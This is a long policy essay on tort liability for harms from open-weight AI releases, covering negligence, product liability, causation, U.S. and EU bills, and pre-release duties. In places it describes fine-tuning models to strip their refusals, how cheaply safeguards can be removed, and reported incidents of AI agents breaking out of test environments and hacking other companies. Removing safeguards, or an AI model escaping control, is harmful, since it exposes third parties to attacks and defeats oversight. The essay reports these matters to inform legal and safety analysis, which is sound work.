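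RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (2024), by Ketan Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey, covers developers whose models "inflict, or are used to inflict, large-scale harm". For example, a model inflicts harm when it gives a wrong dose, or when an AI agent attacks a stranger's network without being told to. The clinic's intruder instead used a model to inflict harm, and American courts are more reluctant to make a supplier pay for harm of that kind.

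### Duty and the type of loss

Negligence law generally requires reasonable care from anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm. If the break-in had shut down medical equipment and killed someone, the family could argue that the releaser owed this duty. But the patient lost a job, a purely economic loss that courts usually refuse to compensate. After a gas well near Los Angeles began a months-long leak in 2015, thousands of residents moved out and local businesses lost customers. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court ruled that the businesses couldn't recover their lost income, because the leak had not damaged their property or injured anyone connected with their claims.

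The patient has a better chance against the clinic, but the clinic has little money to pay damages. In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), Pennsylvania's highest court let employees sue a hospital group for carelessly exposing their personal data, even though their losses were only financial.

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan wants courts to extend the duty of care to economic and emotional injuries when a model's behavior closely resembles serious human wrongdoing. An agent that stole the records on its own initiative would fit this description, but it is less clear that a model following a thief's orders would.

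### Proving that the releaser was careless

The patient has to name something a reasonable releaser would have done differently, such as testing how dangerous the model became once someone removed its refusals. The best evidence would come from inside the company, in test results it ignored or messages from staff who objected to the release. The patient could also point to precautions that other releasers took. The company can't win just by showing that no other releaser took a given precaution. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tugboats without working radios missed a storm warning and lost their barges, and a federal appeals court held the owners liable although most of the industry didn't supply radios either.

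Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) warn in *Catastrophic Liability* that many AI labs disclose too little about their testing and safety measures for anyone to establish liability properly, and propose more thorough safety documentation. Open weights solve part of this problem. The patient's expert can run the published files years later and measure what the model could do at release, which may be impossible with a hosted model that the company has since retired. But the files don't show what the company knew. The patient can demand internal documents only if the lawsuit survives the company's first attempt to have it dismissed.

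Ramakrishnan would make this step easier for some victims. He would let a case go to a jury without further evidence of carelessness if the model behaves much as a human criminal would, or clearly falls short of the safety people can legitimately expect. This would help someone harmed by a misbehaving agent, but not the patient, because the altered copy did what its user asked.

### Whether the weights are a defective product

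Product liability could spare the patient from proving carelessness, at least for some kinds of defect, but it applies only to products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people ate mushrooms they had picked using an encyclopedia, and both needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product, though it suggested that software that fails to work as designed might be one. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued a chatbot company over her 14-year-old son's suicide. A federal judge in Florida let her product claims proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed.

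*Garcia* and the suits against OpenAI that Ramakrishnan lists with it belong to the first major batch of injury suits over general-purpose models. The companies sued in these cases host their models. The best-known lawsuits over open models concern copyright: authors sued Meta over Llama, and Getty Images sued Stability AI over the image model Stable Diffusion. Neither dispute is about what a releaser owes to someone injured by a downloaded copy, and Ramakrishnan treats open-source release as one of the areas where product liability has limited scope.

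Even if weights are a product, the stranger who removed the refusals has changed it. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a factory cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine, and a worker's hand went through it. New York's highest court held that the manufacturer was not responsible for a change that destroyed a key safety feature, however foreseeable the change was. The same court added an exception in *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), after a supermarket removed the guard from a meat grinder and a 17-year-old lost a hand in it. The court held that the manufacturer might still have had to warn people about using the machine without the guard.

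The company in the clinic case would have a strong defense under these two rulings, because someone else removed the safety feature and the company had warned about exactly that. So for altered copies, New York law already gives a warning much of the same effect as an exemption. Some other states hold manufacturers responsible for changes they could foresee, and there the same warning would help prove the patient's case.

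### The intruder's crime

The company will also argue that the intruder's crime caused the harm, and courts have disagreed about such arguments. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), relatives of people killed with illegally obtained handguns accused gun makers of careless marketing and distribution. New York's highest court held that the makers owed the victims no duty of care, partly because the connection between them was so remote. (Congress later barred most lawsuits against gun makers over criminal misuse, without asking for any disclosure in return.)

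In *Remsburg v. Docusearch* (2003), an information broker sold a woman's workplace address to a man who went there and killed her. New Hampshire's highest court held that the broker owed her reasonable care, because the broker could foresee that a client might misuse such information.

An open release looks more like *Hamilton* than the broker's case, because the releaser has thousands of unknown users who could attack anyone, while the broker had one customer who was asking about one woman. The patient's best reply is the rule in the Restatement (Second) of Torts that a crime doesn't excuse a defendant if the likelihood of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless.

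### Whether the release made a difference

Even a careless releaser owes nothing if the harm would have happened anyway. Suppose the intruder had a 40% chance of breaking into the clinic with the company's model and a 25% chance with the best model already available, and that every attack that would have worked with the earlier model would also have worked with the company's. Then 25 of every 40 successful break-ins would have happened without the release. The chance that the release caused this one is 15 in 40, or 37.5%.

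With p₁ as the chance of success with the new model and p₀ as the chance without it:

**Probability that the release caused the harm = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁**

The patient has to show that the release more likely than not caused the harm. That probability exceeds 50% only if the release more than doubled the risk. American courts have used similar arithmetic in cases about drugs and chemicals. In this example, every victim who relies on statistics alone would lose, even though the release increases successful break-ins by 60%.

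With better evidence, the claim could still succeed. An expert could rebuild the clinic's network and attack it repeatedly with both models. If the police seized the intruder's computer, they might find logs showing that an older model had already failed.

The patient could also object to the comparison. A poisoner can't escape liability by proving that someone else was waiting to shoot the victim, and a court might likewise ignore a model that the intruder could have used but didn't. The law is unsettled on how far this reasoning would help against a company that only supplied a tool.

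### Dividing the damages

Even if the patient wins, the jury may blame others more than the company. Suppose the loss is $200,000, and the jury assigns 70% of the fault to the intruder, 15% to the modifier, 10% to the clinic and 5% to the company. Where the law makes them jointly liable, the patient can collect the full $200,000 from the company. Many states have limited or abolished that rule, and there the company might owe only its 5% share, which is $10,000. An expert witness could cost more than that, so few lawyers would take the case.

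A claim is much more likely to succeed if a child gets an overdose because medical software confuses micrograms with milligrams. Suppose the software runs on unaltered weights, and the releaser promoted the model for medical use without testing it on doses. The injury is physical, nobody committed a crime, and the model is known. The releaser can still blame the software firm for not doing its own testing, but the child's family has a serious claim.

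If a doctor had relied on the software, the RISE Act could remove the victim's claim against the releaser, because a releaser that never ran the test has no known dosing problem to disclose. In the clinic case, the claim would probably fail even without an exemption. Exemptions therefore hurt victims most where liability is most likely to work.

### Finding a releaser and making it pay

Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek are all in China. An American court can hear a case against them only if they have enough connection with the place where the patient sues, and posting files for anyone to download may not be enough. A patient who wins may still be unable to collect damages, since Chinese courts have enforced few American judgments. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) finds that research on responsible AI has focused much less on compensation than on preventing harm, particularly when the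 harm crosses borders.

The AI LEAD Act, a US Senate bill introduced in 2025, would require foreign developers to name an American agent to receive legal papers before offering an AI system in the United States, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary. Developers who did not name one would be barred from deploying the system there. This would make it easier to sue a foreign developer, but not to collect damages. The threat of a ban would matter more to a company with paying American customers than to an anonymous uploader.

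Under the same bill, firms that deploy a system could be liable for unauthorised changes or misuse, but could ask to be dismissed from the lawsuit if the developer is available and solvent, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). These firms would then have a reason to prefer models from a releaser that victims can sue, because otherwise they might have to pay the damages themselves.

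Derivatives can also make it hard to identify the releaser. The intruder's copy had a new name, and the patient may never find out which company's weights it came from. Courts have occasionally helped people who couldn't identify the maker of a product. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's highest court allowed a woman whose mother had taken a harmful pregnancy drug to sue several manufacturers, each of which would pay according to its market share. That made sense because they had all made the drug to the same formula. In *Hamilton*, the New York court refused to do this for handguns, which differ from one another, as AI models do.

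A very large loss can also exceed everything the releaser owns. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* argues for strict liability and wider use of punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss. Suppose a $1 million accident reveals that a releaser also ran a 1-in-1,000 risk of a $100 billion disaster. The disaster would bankrupt the releaser, but a court could add the $100 million expected loss to the damages for the accident, while the releaser can still pay. American courts would struggle to do this because the U.S. Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional.

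Each of these obstacles reduces the share of the harm that the releaser pays for. Suppose investigators can identify the original model in 50% of misuse cases, a court can reach the releaser in 60% of those, the victim wins 40% of those lawsuits, and 80% of the winners collect. If the cases are of similar size, the releaser pays for about 10% of the harm. In the earlier example, the precaution was worth its cost only if that share reached 20%. For accidents in commercial products that use unaltered weights, the figures might be 95%, 60%, 60% and 90%. The releaser would then pay for about 31% of the harm, and the precaution would be worthwhile. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how liability could make releasers more careful about accidents while doing little about crime.

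### The case against liability

On 24 July 2026, a group of companies published Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter to policymakers. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories by 2 August and credited Microsoft with organising it. The letter mainly opposes bans and "premature restrictions" on open models. It doesn't mention lawsuits, but its arguments also apply to them.

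The letter concedes that after release "the weights are beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace. Its signatories regard this as a reason to avoid a ban, but opponents of liability can also use it, because the threat of a lawsuit can't make a releaser stop strangers from altering a model if it has no way to stop them. Slater (2026) argues in *Supporting Openness & Safety* that a developer's duties should match its actual knowledge and control. He describes how California changed a law on checking users' ages after open-source developers explained that they had no central accounts they could use for the checks.

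The benefits that the letter lists, such as wider access and more competition, go mostly to other people, but the releaser would have to pay for all the harm. Small developers are the most exposed. If defending a lawsuit costs $1 million, a lab with a budget of $2 million may decide not to publish even if it is sure to win.

The decline of the small aircraft industry suggests that this fear is reasonable. American manufacturers shipped about 17,800 small aircraft in 1978 and fewer than 1,000 in 1994. Cessna stopped making its piston-engined models in 1986, blaming the cost of liability. A recession and a large supply of used planes also hurt sales, so lawsuits explain only part of the fall. But Cessna resumed production after Congress barred most lawsuits over aircraft more than 18 years old.

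If American companies stopped publishing weights, users could switch to Chinese models. Masnick, who writes for the technology site Techdirt, argues that restrictions would guarantee that people build the wider open ecosystem on foreign tools. This could leave the patient worse off than now, because the intruder would still have a capable model but its releaser would be even harder to sue.

The signatories have their own interests. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and Hugging Face distributes the models. That doesn't make them wrong, and the argument about foreign models is hard to answer while Chinese companies keep releasing strong ones.

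### The case for requiring reasonable care

A releaser has complete control over a model until publication and little afterward. It chose the training data, ran the tests, and knows more about the model than anyone else, and nobody can reverse its decision to publish. Slater's principle therefore supports a duty of care before publication, even if it rules out a duty to supervise every downloaded copy.

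The complaint that releasers would pay for everyone else's benefits is mostly an objection to strict liability. Suppose a release is worth $50 million to society, of which the releaser receives $5 million, and the earlier $1 million precaution cuts the expected harm from $10 million to $5 million. Society does best if the releaser takes the precaution and releases the model, for a net gain of $44 million.

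| Rule | What the releaser does | Releaser's net gain | Society's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full exemption | Publishes without the precaution | $5 million | $40 million |
| Strict liability | Keeps the model back, to avoid losing $1 million | 0 | 0 |
| Negligence | Publishes with the precaution | $4 million | $44 million |

Negligence works best in the table's example, though it leaves victims with $5 million of uncompensated harm. Ramakrishnan defends it partly because it is more sensitive to benefits to others. The table assumes that lawsuits always succeed and that courts can tell which precautions are reasonable.

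The argument about small developers is partly right. What counts as reasonable care depends on the danger, so a student who fine-tunes a model to write poems would have to do almost nothing. But an expensive lawsuit can ruin even a careful defendant. A legislature could respond by exempting small, low-risk releases. SB 3444 does nearly the reverse, protecting only the developers of the largest models.

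The argument about foreign models is weaker for companies that also do business in America. Moonshot, for example, could lose paying customers there. American courts can also reach an American integrator that builds on a Chinese model. Neither point helps against an intruder who downloads the files directly.

Ramakrishnan supports negligence liability, but he warns that fear of lawsuits may discourage developers from investigating or disclosing new risks, which society depends on them to discover. He wants government institutions or credible neutral experts to have the power to check that developers investigate and reduce the risks, and he doesn't conclude that the law should exempt developers from liability.

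### Comparing a release with what was already available

Whether a releaser was careless depends on how much risk its model added. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues set out a test for this marginal risk in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). An analyst first identifies a specific threat, then examines how serious it already is and how well existing defences work. The analyst next looks for evidence of the additional risk from open models compared with existing tools, such as web search or closed models, then considers how easily society could defend against it and states the assumptions behind the answer.

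The test prevents a court from blaming a releaser for what people could already do without the model. If a model explains how to pick a lock and thousands of websites do the same, publishing the model adds little risk. The test also requires a claimant to produce evidence, such as an experiment in which some people attempt a task with the model and others with existing tools.

The choice of comparison can change the result completely. A closed model with the same abilities is a poor baseline if its host watches for abuse and bans accounts, because an attacker could not easily use it instead. Comparing each release with the newest open model can hide risk that builds up over many releases. If ten companies each publish a model that raises the risk of attack by 10% over the one before, each can truthfully say that it added only a little, but together they have multiplied the risk by about 2.6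 (1.1¹⁰).

Courts or regulators could compare each model with those available a year earlier. They would then catch the gradual increase in risk, but would also blame each releaser for some risk that its competitors had already created. Releasers should also apply the test to benefits. A company that defends a release by saying its model is no more dangerous than five similar ones has also admitted that the public could have used those five instead.

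### Bills before the US Congress

Most of the liability proposals of late 2026 respond to incidents in which companies lost control of their own AI agents. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), cites models that broke out of test environments and hacked other companies. The proposals therefore suit cases where a model causes harm on its own better than cases where a stranger uses it to cause harm.

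Representative Lori Trahan published a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October. The draft would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers when their agents cause harm (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). A hosted agent clearly belongs to its developer, but if a stranger builds an agent on downloaded weights, a court would have to decide whose agent it is. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy raises the same difficulty. It would make both the operators and the developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). The clinic's intruder is obviously an operator, but the developer could be the releaser, the modifier or both.

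The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft from December, would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). This wouldn't obviously help the patient, because the intruder intended the break-in. The draft's other powers may matter more for open weights. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before deployment, and the Commerce Secretary could block a dangerous release. If publishing weights counts as deployment, as it does under the Illinois act, the government could act while it still had a chance to prevent the harm. The draft's emergency orders to halt a model would do much less once people had downloaded it. Most of the measures would take effect only after 18 months.

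Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would also let the government block dangerous models, but it relies on independent organisations to evaluate them and sets no binding federal safety standards. The bill would help with open weights only if models were evaluated before their weights were published. Hashim and colleagues note that it would leave stronger state laws in place, whereas the original version would have overridden state laws on frontier AI (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*).

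Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a different bill in September. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which relays a Reuters report, it would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks and let the government block some unsafe models. It would cover only the most advanced models, and Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies that have them. An open model a few months behind those might fall outside the bill. The draft would also override state AI laws. Victims would lose far more if that included ordinary negligence claims, which come from state law.

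An earlier draft from March would have given both developers and deployers a duty to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). For open weights, "foreseeable" could be a very broad standard, and a frank risk disclosure would count against the releaser unless the law also considered what the releaser could reasonably have prevented.

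American judges may develop their own rules before Congress acts. The American Law Institute, which writes the Restatements, approved a project in October 2024 to identify principles of civil liability for AI. Ramakrishnan is one of the participants.

### Europe's withdrawn directive

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help victims who sue for negligence under national law. If a victim showed that a company had broken a relevant duty of care, and that this had probably affected what the AI system did, the directive would have let a court presume that the breach caused the system's behavior. The company could then have tried to disprove it. Courts could also have ordered companies to hand over evidence about high-risk systems. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement.

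The directive might have helped the child with the overdose, whose family would otherwise have to explain how a careless decision in training led to a particular wrong answer. It would have done less for the patient. A general coding model is not usually a high-risk system, so the rule on handing over evidence would not have applied. The presumption would have linked the company's carelessness to the model's output, but the patient would still have had to deal with the intruder's crime and the modifier's changes. The directive would have helped the patient mainly by covering any loss that national negligence law recognises, which could include losing a job. The new Product Liability Directive has its own rules on evidence and presumptions, but covers fewer kinds of loss.

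Some members of the European Parliament want to return to the subject. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute says in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) that Kim van Sparrentak, Brando Benifei and Axel Voss were among those who saw gaps in the law after the recent incidents with AI agents. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, says the AI Act already deals with the risks from autonomous agents. As in Washington, the debate is about companies that lose control of their own systems, not those that deliberately give up control by releasing model weights.

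## Duties a releaser can meet before publishing weights

Until a releaser publishes a model's weights, it controls every copy and can still retrain, delay or cancel the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* illustrates the value of that control with OpenAI's hosted model GPT-4o. OpenAI updated the model in April 2025, then restored the old version after outsiders found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download more than three million times a month.

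A duty of care for open releases therefore has to apply mostly before publication. The possible duties range from extra testing to withholding the weights. Unlike a warning, some of them could reduce deliberate misuse, because they don't depend on the user's good faith.

### Testing the model as others could alter it

Testing a model as published shows little about what other people could modify it to do. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers therefore modified private copies as an attacker might. They fine-tuned the copies until they almost never refused a request, then trained them to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). The researchers assumed an attacker with technical skill, specialist data and at least $1 million of computing, but without the means to build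 a comparable model from scratch.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company wanted to know whether an attacker could bring the model up to the danger level it calls "High", which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. It also wanted to know whether the release would significantly advance what open models could already do in biology.

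Wallace and colleagues compared the altered model with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below High, and with open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. In biology, the altered model beat o3 by one point on one of four internal tests and did worse on the other three. On four further tests, run with the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, it averaged about the same as o3 and three to five points more than DeepSeek's model. The extra training barely improved the altered model's hacking, and it never beat o3 on those tests. None of the models could complete an attack on a simulated network without hints.

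OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that the altered model did not reach High in either field. Wallace and colleagues judged that the release might add a little to the biological abilities already available in open models. They say their findings contributed to the decision to publish.

In the study, OpenAI fine-tuned only its own model, gpt-oss, so it underestimated what an attacker could do with rival open models and overstated how much gpt-oss added. But its training data were limited and its tools simple, so a better-equipped attacker might have got more out of gpt-oss. OpenAI also set the danger level, ran most of the tests and judged the result itself.

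The best-documented successor comes from Thinking Machines, an American company that released two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, in July 2026. Its post *A Safe Path to Open Weights* reports that four outside organisations tested Inkling before release, covering general misuse, vulnerable users, weapons and hacking, and attempts by the model to escape control. The company also fine-tuned copies to comply with harmful requests. It concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. Outside testing is an improvement on a company judging itself, but the post gives conclusions without scores. The fine-tuning also aimed only at compliance, whereas OpenAI tried to increase its own model's dangerous abilities as well.

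Few releasers have reported testing altered copies of their models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* examined the documentation of ten heavily downloaded model families from 2025, one per developer, and found such tests only for gpt-oss. Other developers may have run tests without reporting them.

The effort required depends on the model. A round of fine-tuning took about 17 hours on two high-end chips for a small research model discussed below. A study like OpenAI's needs far more computing power, as well as biologists and security specialists to prepare the data and judge the answers.

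Open weights make a releaser's duty to test unusually easy to check, because a court's expert can download the same files, alter them and repeat the test. But the expert might use techniques unknown at the time of release, so the court also needs to know what the releaser assumed about attackers. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) suggests that developers describe the attacker before they start testing, much as medical researchers publish their analysis plan before a trial. The description would cover the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A court could then see whether "no serious danger" referred to attacks by an amateur or by a criminal gang with $1 million.

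Even a good test gives only limited reassurance. Zhang cites the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) explains that the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the worst that could happen. A negligence rule can still work under these limits, because it requires the releaser to take reasonable care, not to prove that the model is safe.

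Test results also go out of date. Tse and colleagues want developers to retest the affected parts of a model after any material change to its training data, training methods, architecture, tools or form of release. Moving from a hosted service to open weights would be such a change. SB 3444, by contrast, would have let a developer rely on its evaluation of an earlier model if the developer didn't reasonably foresee a material difference.

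### Removing dangerous material from the training data

An attacker can't extract dangerous knowledge that a model never learned. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this idea by training several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. The team used a list of keywords to flag documents that might contain knowledge useful for biological weapons. In the strictest version, they removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training data. In a milder version, a second program checked the flagged documents in the data for the final phase of training and put the harmless ones back. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training.

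The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on tests of unrelated abilities. They also resisted up to 10,000 fine-tuning steps (small adjustments to the weights) on 300 million tokens of text about dangerous biology. That is more than ten times what the best safeguards added after training had withstood.

The results for innocent fine-tuning may matter just as much. When the researchers fine-tuned the filtered models on ordinary encyclopedia text, the dangerous knowledge did not appear, but the same kind of fine-tuning quickly defeated a leading safeguard added after training. A hospital that fine-tunes a filtered model on its discharge letters would therefore be much less likely to restore dangerous biological knowledge by accident, although it could still weaken the model's refusals.

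O'Brien and colleagues list several limits:

- The models were small, weaker than other open models of their size, and not trained to hold a conversation.
- The tests were mostly multiple-choice questions about fairly harmless knowledge that stands in for the real danger.
- A filtered model could still use dangerous information that a user gave it.
- In absolute terms, 10,000 steps is not very much.

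They expect an attacker's main difficulty to be getting good training data. The research collection they used for their own attacks was part of a project that cost more than $200,000.

Filtering worked less well for OpenAI, which roughly halved several biology-related datasets in gpt-oss's training. Wallace and colleagues found that the model did about as well in biology as a similar OpenAI model trained without that reduction. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* suggests that filtering works better against knowledge of a whole scientific field than against narrow topics or general tendencies, such as a willingness to be abusive.

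Nobody has yet shown that filtering training data works for hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. This weakens the patient's argument in the clinic case that the company should have filtered out attack code, since doing so might also have ruined the model for people who fix software.

More recent experiments are promising but small. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical text and also trained the model to suppress medical knowledge while it was still learning everything else. At one billion weights, an attacker needed over 20 times as much medical text to restore the knowledge as with filtering alone. Rathi and Radford, cited in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), found that filtering had a stronger effect on larger models, in tests of up to 1.8 billion weights. The largest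 open models have hundreds of times as many weights as the models in *Deep Ignorance*, so these trends may not hold for them.

Filtering training data takes little computing power, but it also removes useful text, and the developer has to decide on it before training begins. It would be unfair to blame a releaser in 2026 for not filtering the data for a model it trained before anyone had shown that the method works.

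A developer may not have to give up the filtered knowledge altogether. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that a developer can train the missing material back in fairly efficiently, but that an outsider would find this expensive. It proposes offering a filtered model to the public and a complete one to trusted users. The proposal concerns closed models, but a releaser could do something similar by publishing the filtered weights and hosting the complete model for vetted laboratories.

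Checking whether a releaser has met this duty is harder than checking a test, because releasers rarely publish their training data. A court could order the releaser to hand over the filter, its settings and a sample of what it removed. Researchers are developing cryptographic proofs that a releaser left certain data out, but these require far too much computing to use on a large model.

### Making safeguards harder to remove

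Current safeguards are not durable. Developers of new methods often report that a safeguard survives fine-tuning on thousands of harmful examples. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that even the best of these methods last only several hundred steps when other researchers attack them. Safeguards that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Enough further training can undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make removal expensive, but even thousands of training steps may cost only tens of dollars.

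O'Brien and colleagues found that combining filtered training data with an added safeguard worked better against several kinds of attack than using either alone, but no combination held up against the strongest attack they tried.

A court therefore shouldn't call a releaser careless just because someone removed its safeguards. It could reasonably expect the releaser to use inexpensive safeguarding methods, and to have an outside team attack the safeguards before claiming that they last. The developer's own durability figures deserve little weight. When deciding whether to publish, the releaser should also assume that the safeguards are already gone. In the clinic case, the company knew that further training could undo the refusals, so it couldn't rely on them to justify the release.

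Releasers can also publish a separate program that screens requests and answers, as Alibaba and IBM have done. Anyone who runs the model can switch this filter off, so it won't stop a determined attacker. But Tse and colleagues point out that it helps prevent accidents and gives downstream developers something to build on. A ready-made filter is more useful to the hospital than a warning that it may need one.

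### Releasing in stages

In a staged release, the developer first lets people use the model on its own servers, then releases the weights after seeing how they use it. Thinking Machines proposes several stages. Selected defenders get early access to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. Vetted defenders can then fine-tune the model on the company's servers, and vetted safety researchers can examine its internal workings. The public gets monitored access before anyone can download the weights. The company can stop at any stage if the evidence is bad.

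Thinking Machines sells a hosted fine-tuning service, so it has a commercial interest in recommending that stage. It also partly staged its own release. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that the company published Inkling's weights at launch but only previewed Inkling-Small, withholding the smaller model's weights until it had finished testing.

Z.ai went further with GLM-5.3. According to the framework it co-wrote, security partners evaluated the model in controlled settings, then the company opened its hosted service to more people and published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

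It is hard to say how much harm this prevented. The Firefox exploits that Epoch AI reported in October came from the same model, and early access for security partners would not necessarily have prevented them. Staging is better at revealing faults that appear in ordinary use. If a hosted model kept confusing micrograms with milligrams, doctors might report it within weeks, and the company could correct the model before publishing the weights, which it couldn't recall.

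The main drawback of staging is delay. Open models trail the best closed models by only a few months, so two months of staging could make a new release much less attractive. Thinking Machines also notes that if the stages move too slowly, what defenders learn may be out of date. But a company that is the only host of a popular model can earn money from the delay. Moonshot hosted Kimi K3 for eleven days before it uploaded the weights, and a gap like that could help safety, sales or both.

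To tell the difference, a court or regulator could ask who had access at each stage, what they reported and what the company changed as a result. The best evidence would be a list of stop conditions written by the company before the first stage. Thinking Machines hadn't settled its own conditions when it published its proposal, but it promised a more detailed framework.

### A stricter threshold for open weights

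Tests and stages are useful only if some result would stop the release. Many large AI companies have policies that set capability thresholds, but a company that hosts its model can respond to a worrying result by adding filters or checking users' identities. An open releaser loses those options on publication. The framework by Tse and colleagues therefore sets a wider margin of safety for open weights, based on four considerations:

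- **Deployment environment:** where and how people will run the model. With open weights this could be anywhere, with no central monitoring.
- **Threat source:** who could misuse it. One skilled team can strip the safeguards and republish the model for everyone else.
- **Enabling capability:** what the model can help people do. For open weights, the releaser should measure what a well-resourced attacker could get out of the model after fine-tuning.
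- **Societal resilience:** how well society can withstand and recover from the harm.

A model crosses the threshold when the first three together exceed what society can absorb. Whether a given model is acceptable could therefore change from year to year, depending on how well small clinics and other likely victims can defend themselves.

Suppose testers score hacking ability from 0 to 100, and the limit is 60 for hosted models and 50 for open weights. A company's model scores 45 with its safeguards on, so the company can host it. The company cannot publish the weights, because a skilled team could use them to raise the score to 58.

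Under the framework, the higher score reflects what an attacker can do to the model, and the lower limit reflects how many people could misuse it unseen. The company might object that these adjustments count the same danger twice, but they address different risks. A regulator who adopted both would have to keep the reasons separate, or the margin could become arbitrarily wide.

The result puts the model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the releaser can publish the weights with basic safety practices and documentation, but only if the risk from altered versions is also acceptable. In the yellow zone, the releaser has to stage or restrict access. In the red zone, it suspends the release. Developers also have to review how risk builds up over successive releases.

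The framework is voluntary and contains no numerical margin. Tse and colleagues recommend judging all four considerations together, which gives a releaser a lot of discretion to find its own model acceptable. A court could still check whether the releaser wrote down its limits before seeing the test results and then followed them. A regulator could set the limits itself, at least for biology and hacking, where most of the tests already exist.

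### Keeping the weights back

The surest way to stop people from downloading a dangerous model is not to publish it. In China, where many of the strongest open models come from, scholars are debating when the state should require this. Cheung and Wang describe a proposal that Chen Bing, of Nankai University, made in May 2026 at a meeting convened by the intellectual property court of the Supreme People's Court. Chen would divide open technology into three tiers. Developers would file basic, general-purpose technology with regulators. Strategic and frontier technology would face export controls and a security assessment. Core technology that affects national security would generally stay closed, or would open only within strict limits.

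Another scholar, Huang Li, would ban the publication of weights that could help someone work out how to make components of biological or chemical weapons, or find vulnerabilities in computer systems. The part about vulnerabilities is extremely broad, because almost any strong coding model can find flaws in software. Defenders also use models for this purpose. Read literally, Huang's list would probably have kept Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 closed.

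By August 2026 none of this had become law. But a commentary account run by the state broadcaster had explained tiers to a general audience, and the Ministry of Commerce had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on the most advanced models. The government also has strong reasons to keep models open. Chinese companies have much less computing power than American ones and benefit when developers elsewhere improve their models. State bodies also want models they can run offline.

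The Chinese tiers are mainly about national security, so they would not necessarily protect a foreign clinic. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) criticises the habit of treating openness as a goal in itself and recommends similar tiers based on safety, in which a developer can release more as it demonstrates that the model is safe. A legislator would have to word such a rule carefully, because tests can't prove safety, and a strict requirement of proof would ban every powerful open model.

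Withholding a model denies the public all the benefits of its release, and may achieve little if a similar model is already available. It is most justified when the model would be the first open one with a particular dangerous ability. Some companies already withhold weights for commercial reasons. Alibaba, for instance, published most of the Qwen family but kept Qwen 3 Max closed. Researchers are working on models with removable parts, so that a developer could publish a model without a dangerous skill, but this has worked only at small scale.

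### What reasonable care would require

A single checklist for all releases would demand too much of a student and too little of a frontier company. Learned Hand's formula already adjusts for the risk of each release. The earlier $1 million precaution was well worth taking because it halved a 10% chance of a $100 million disaster. If a model only writes poems and the chance of such a disaster is one in a million, the same precaution saves $50 on average, so the formula would not require it.

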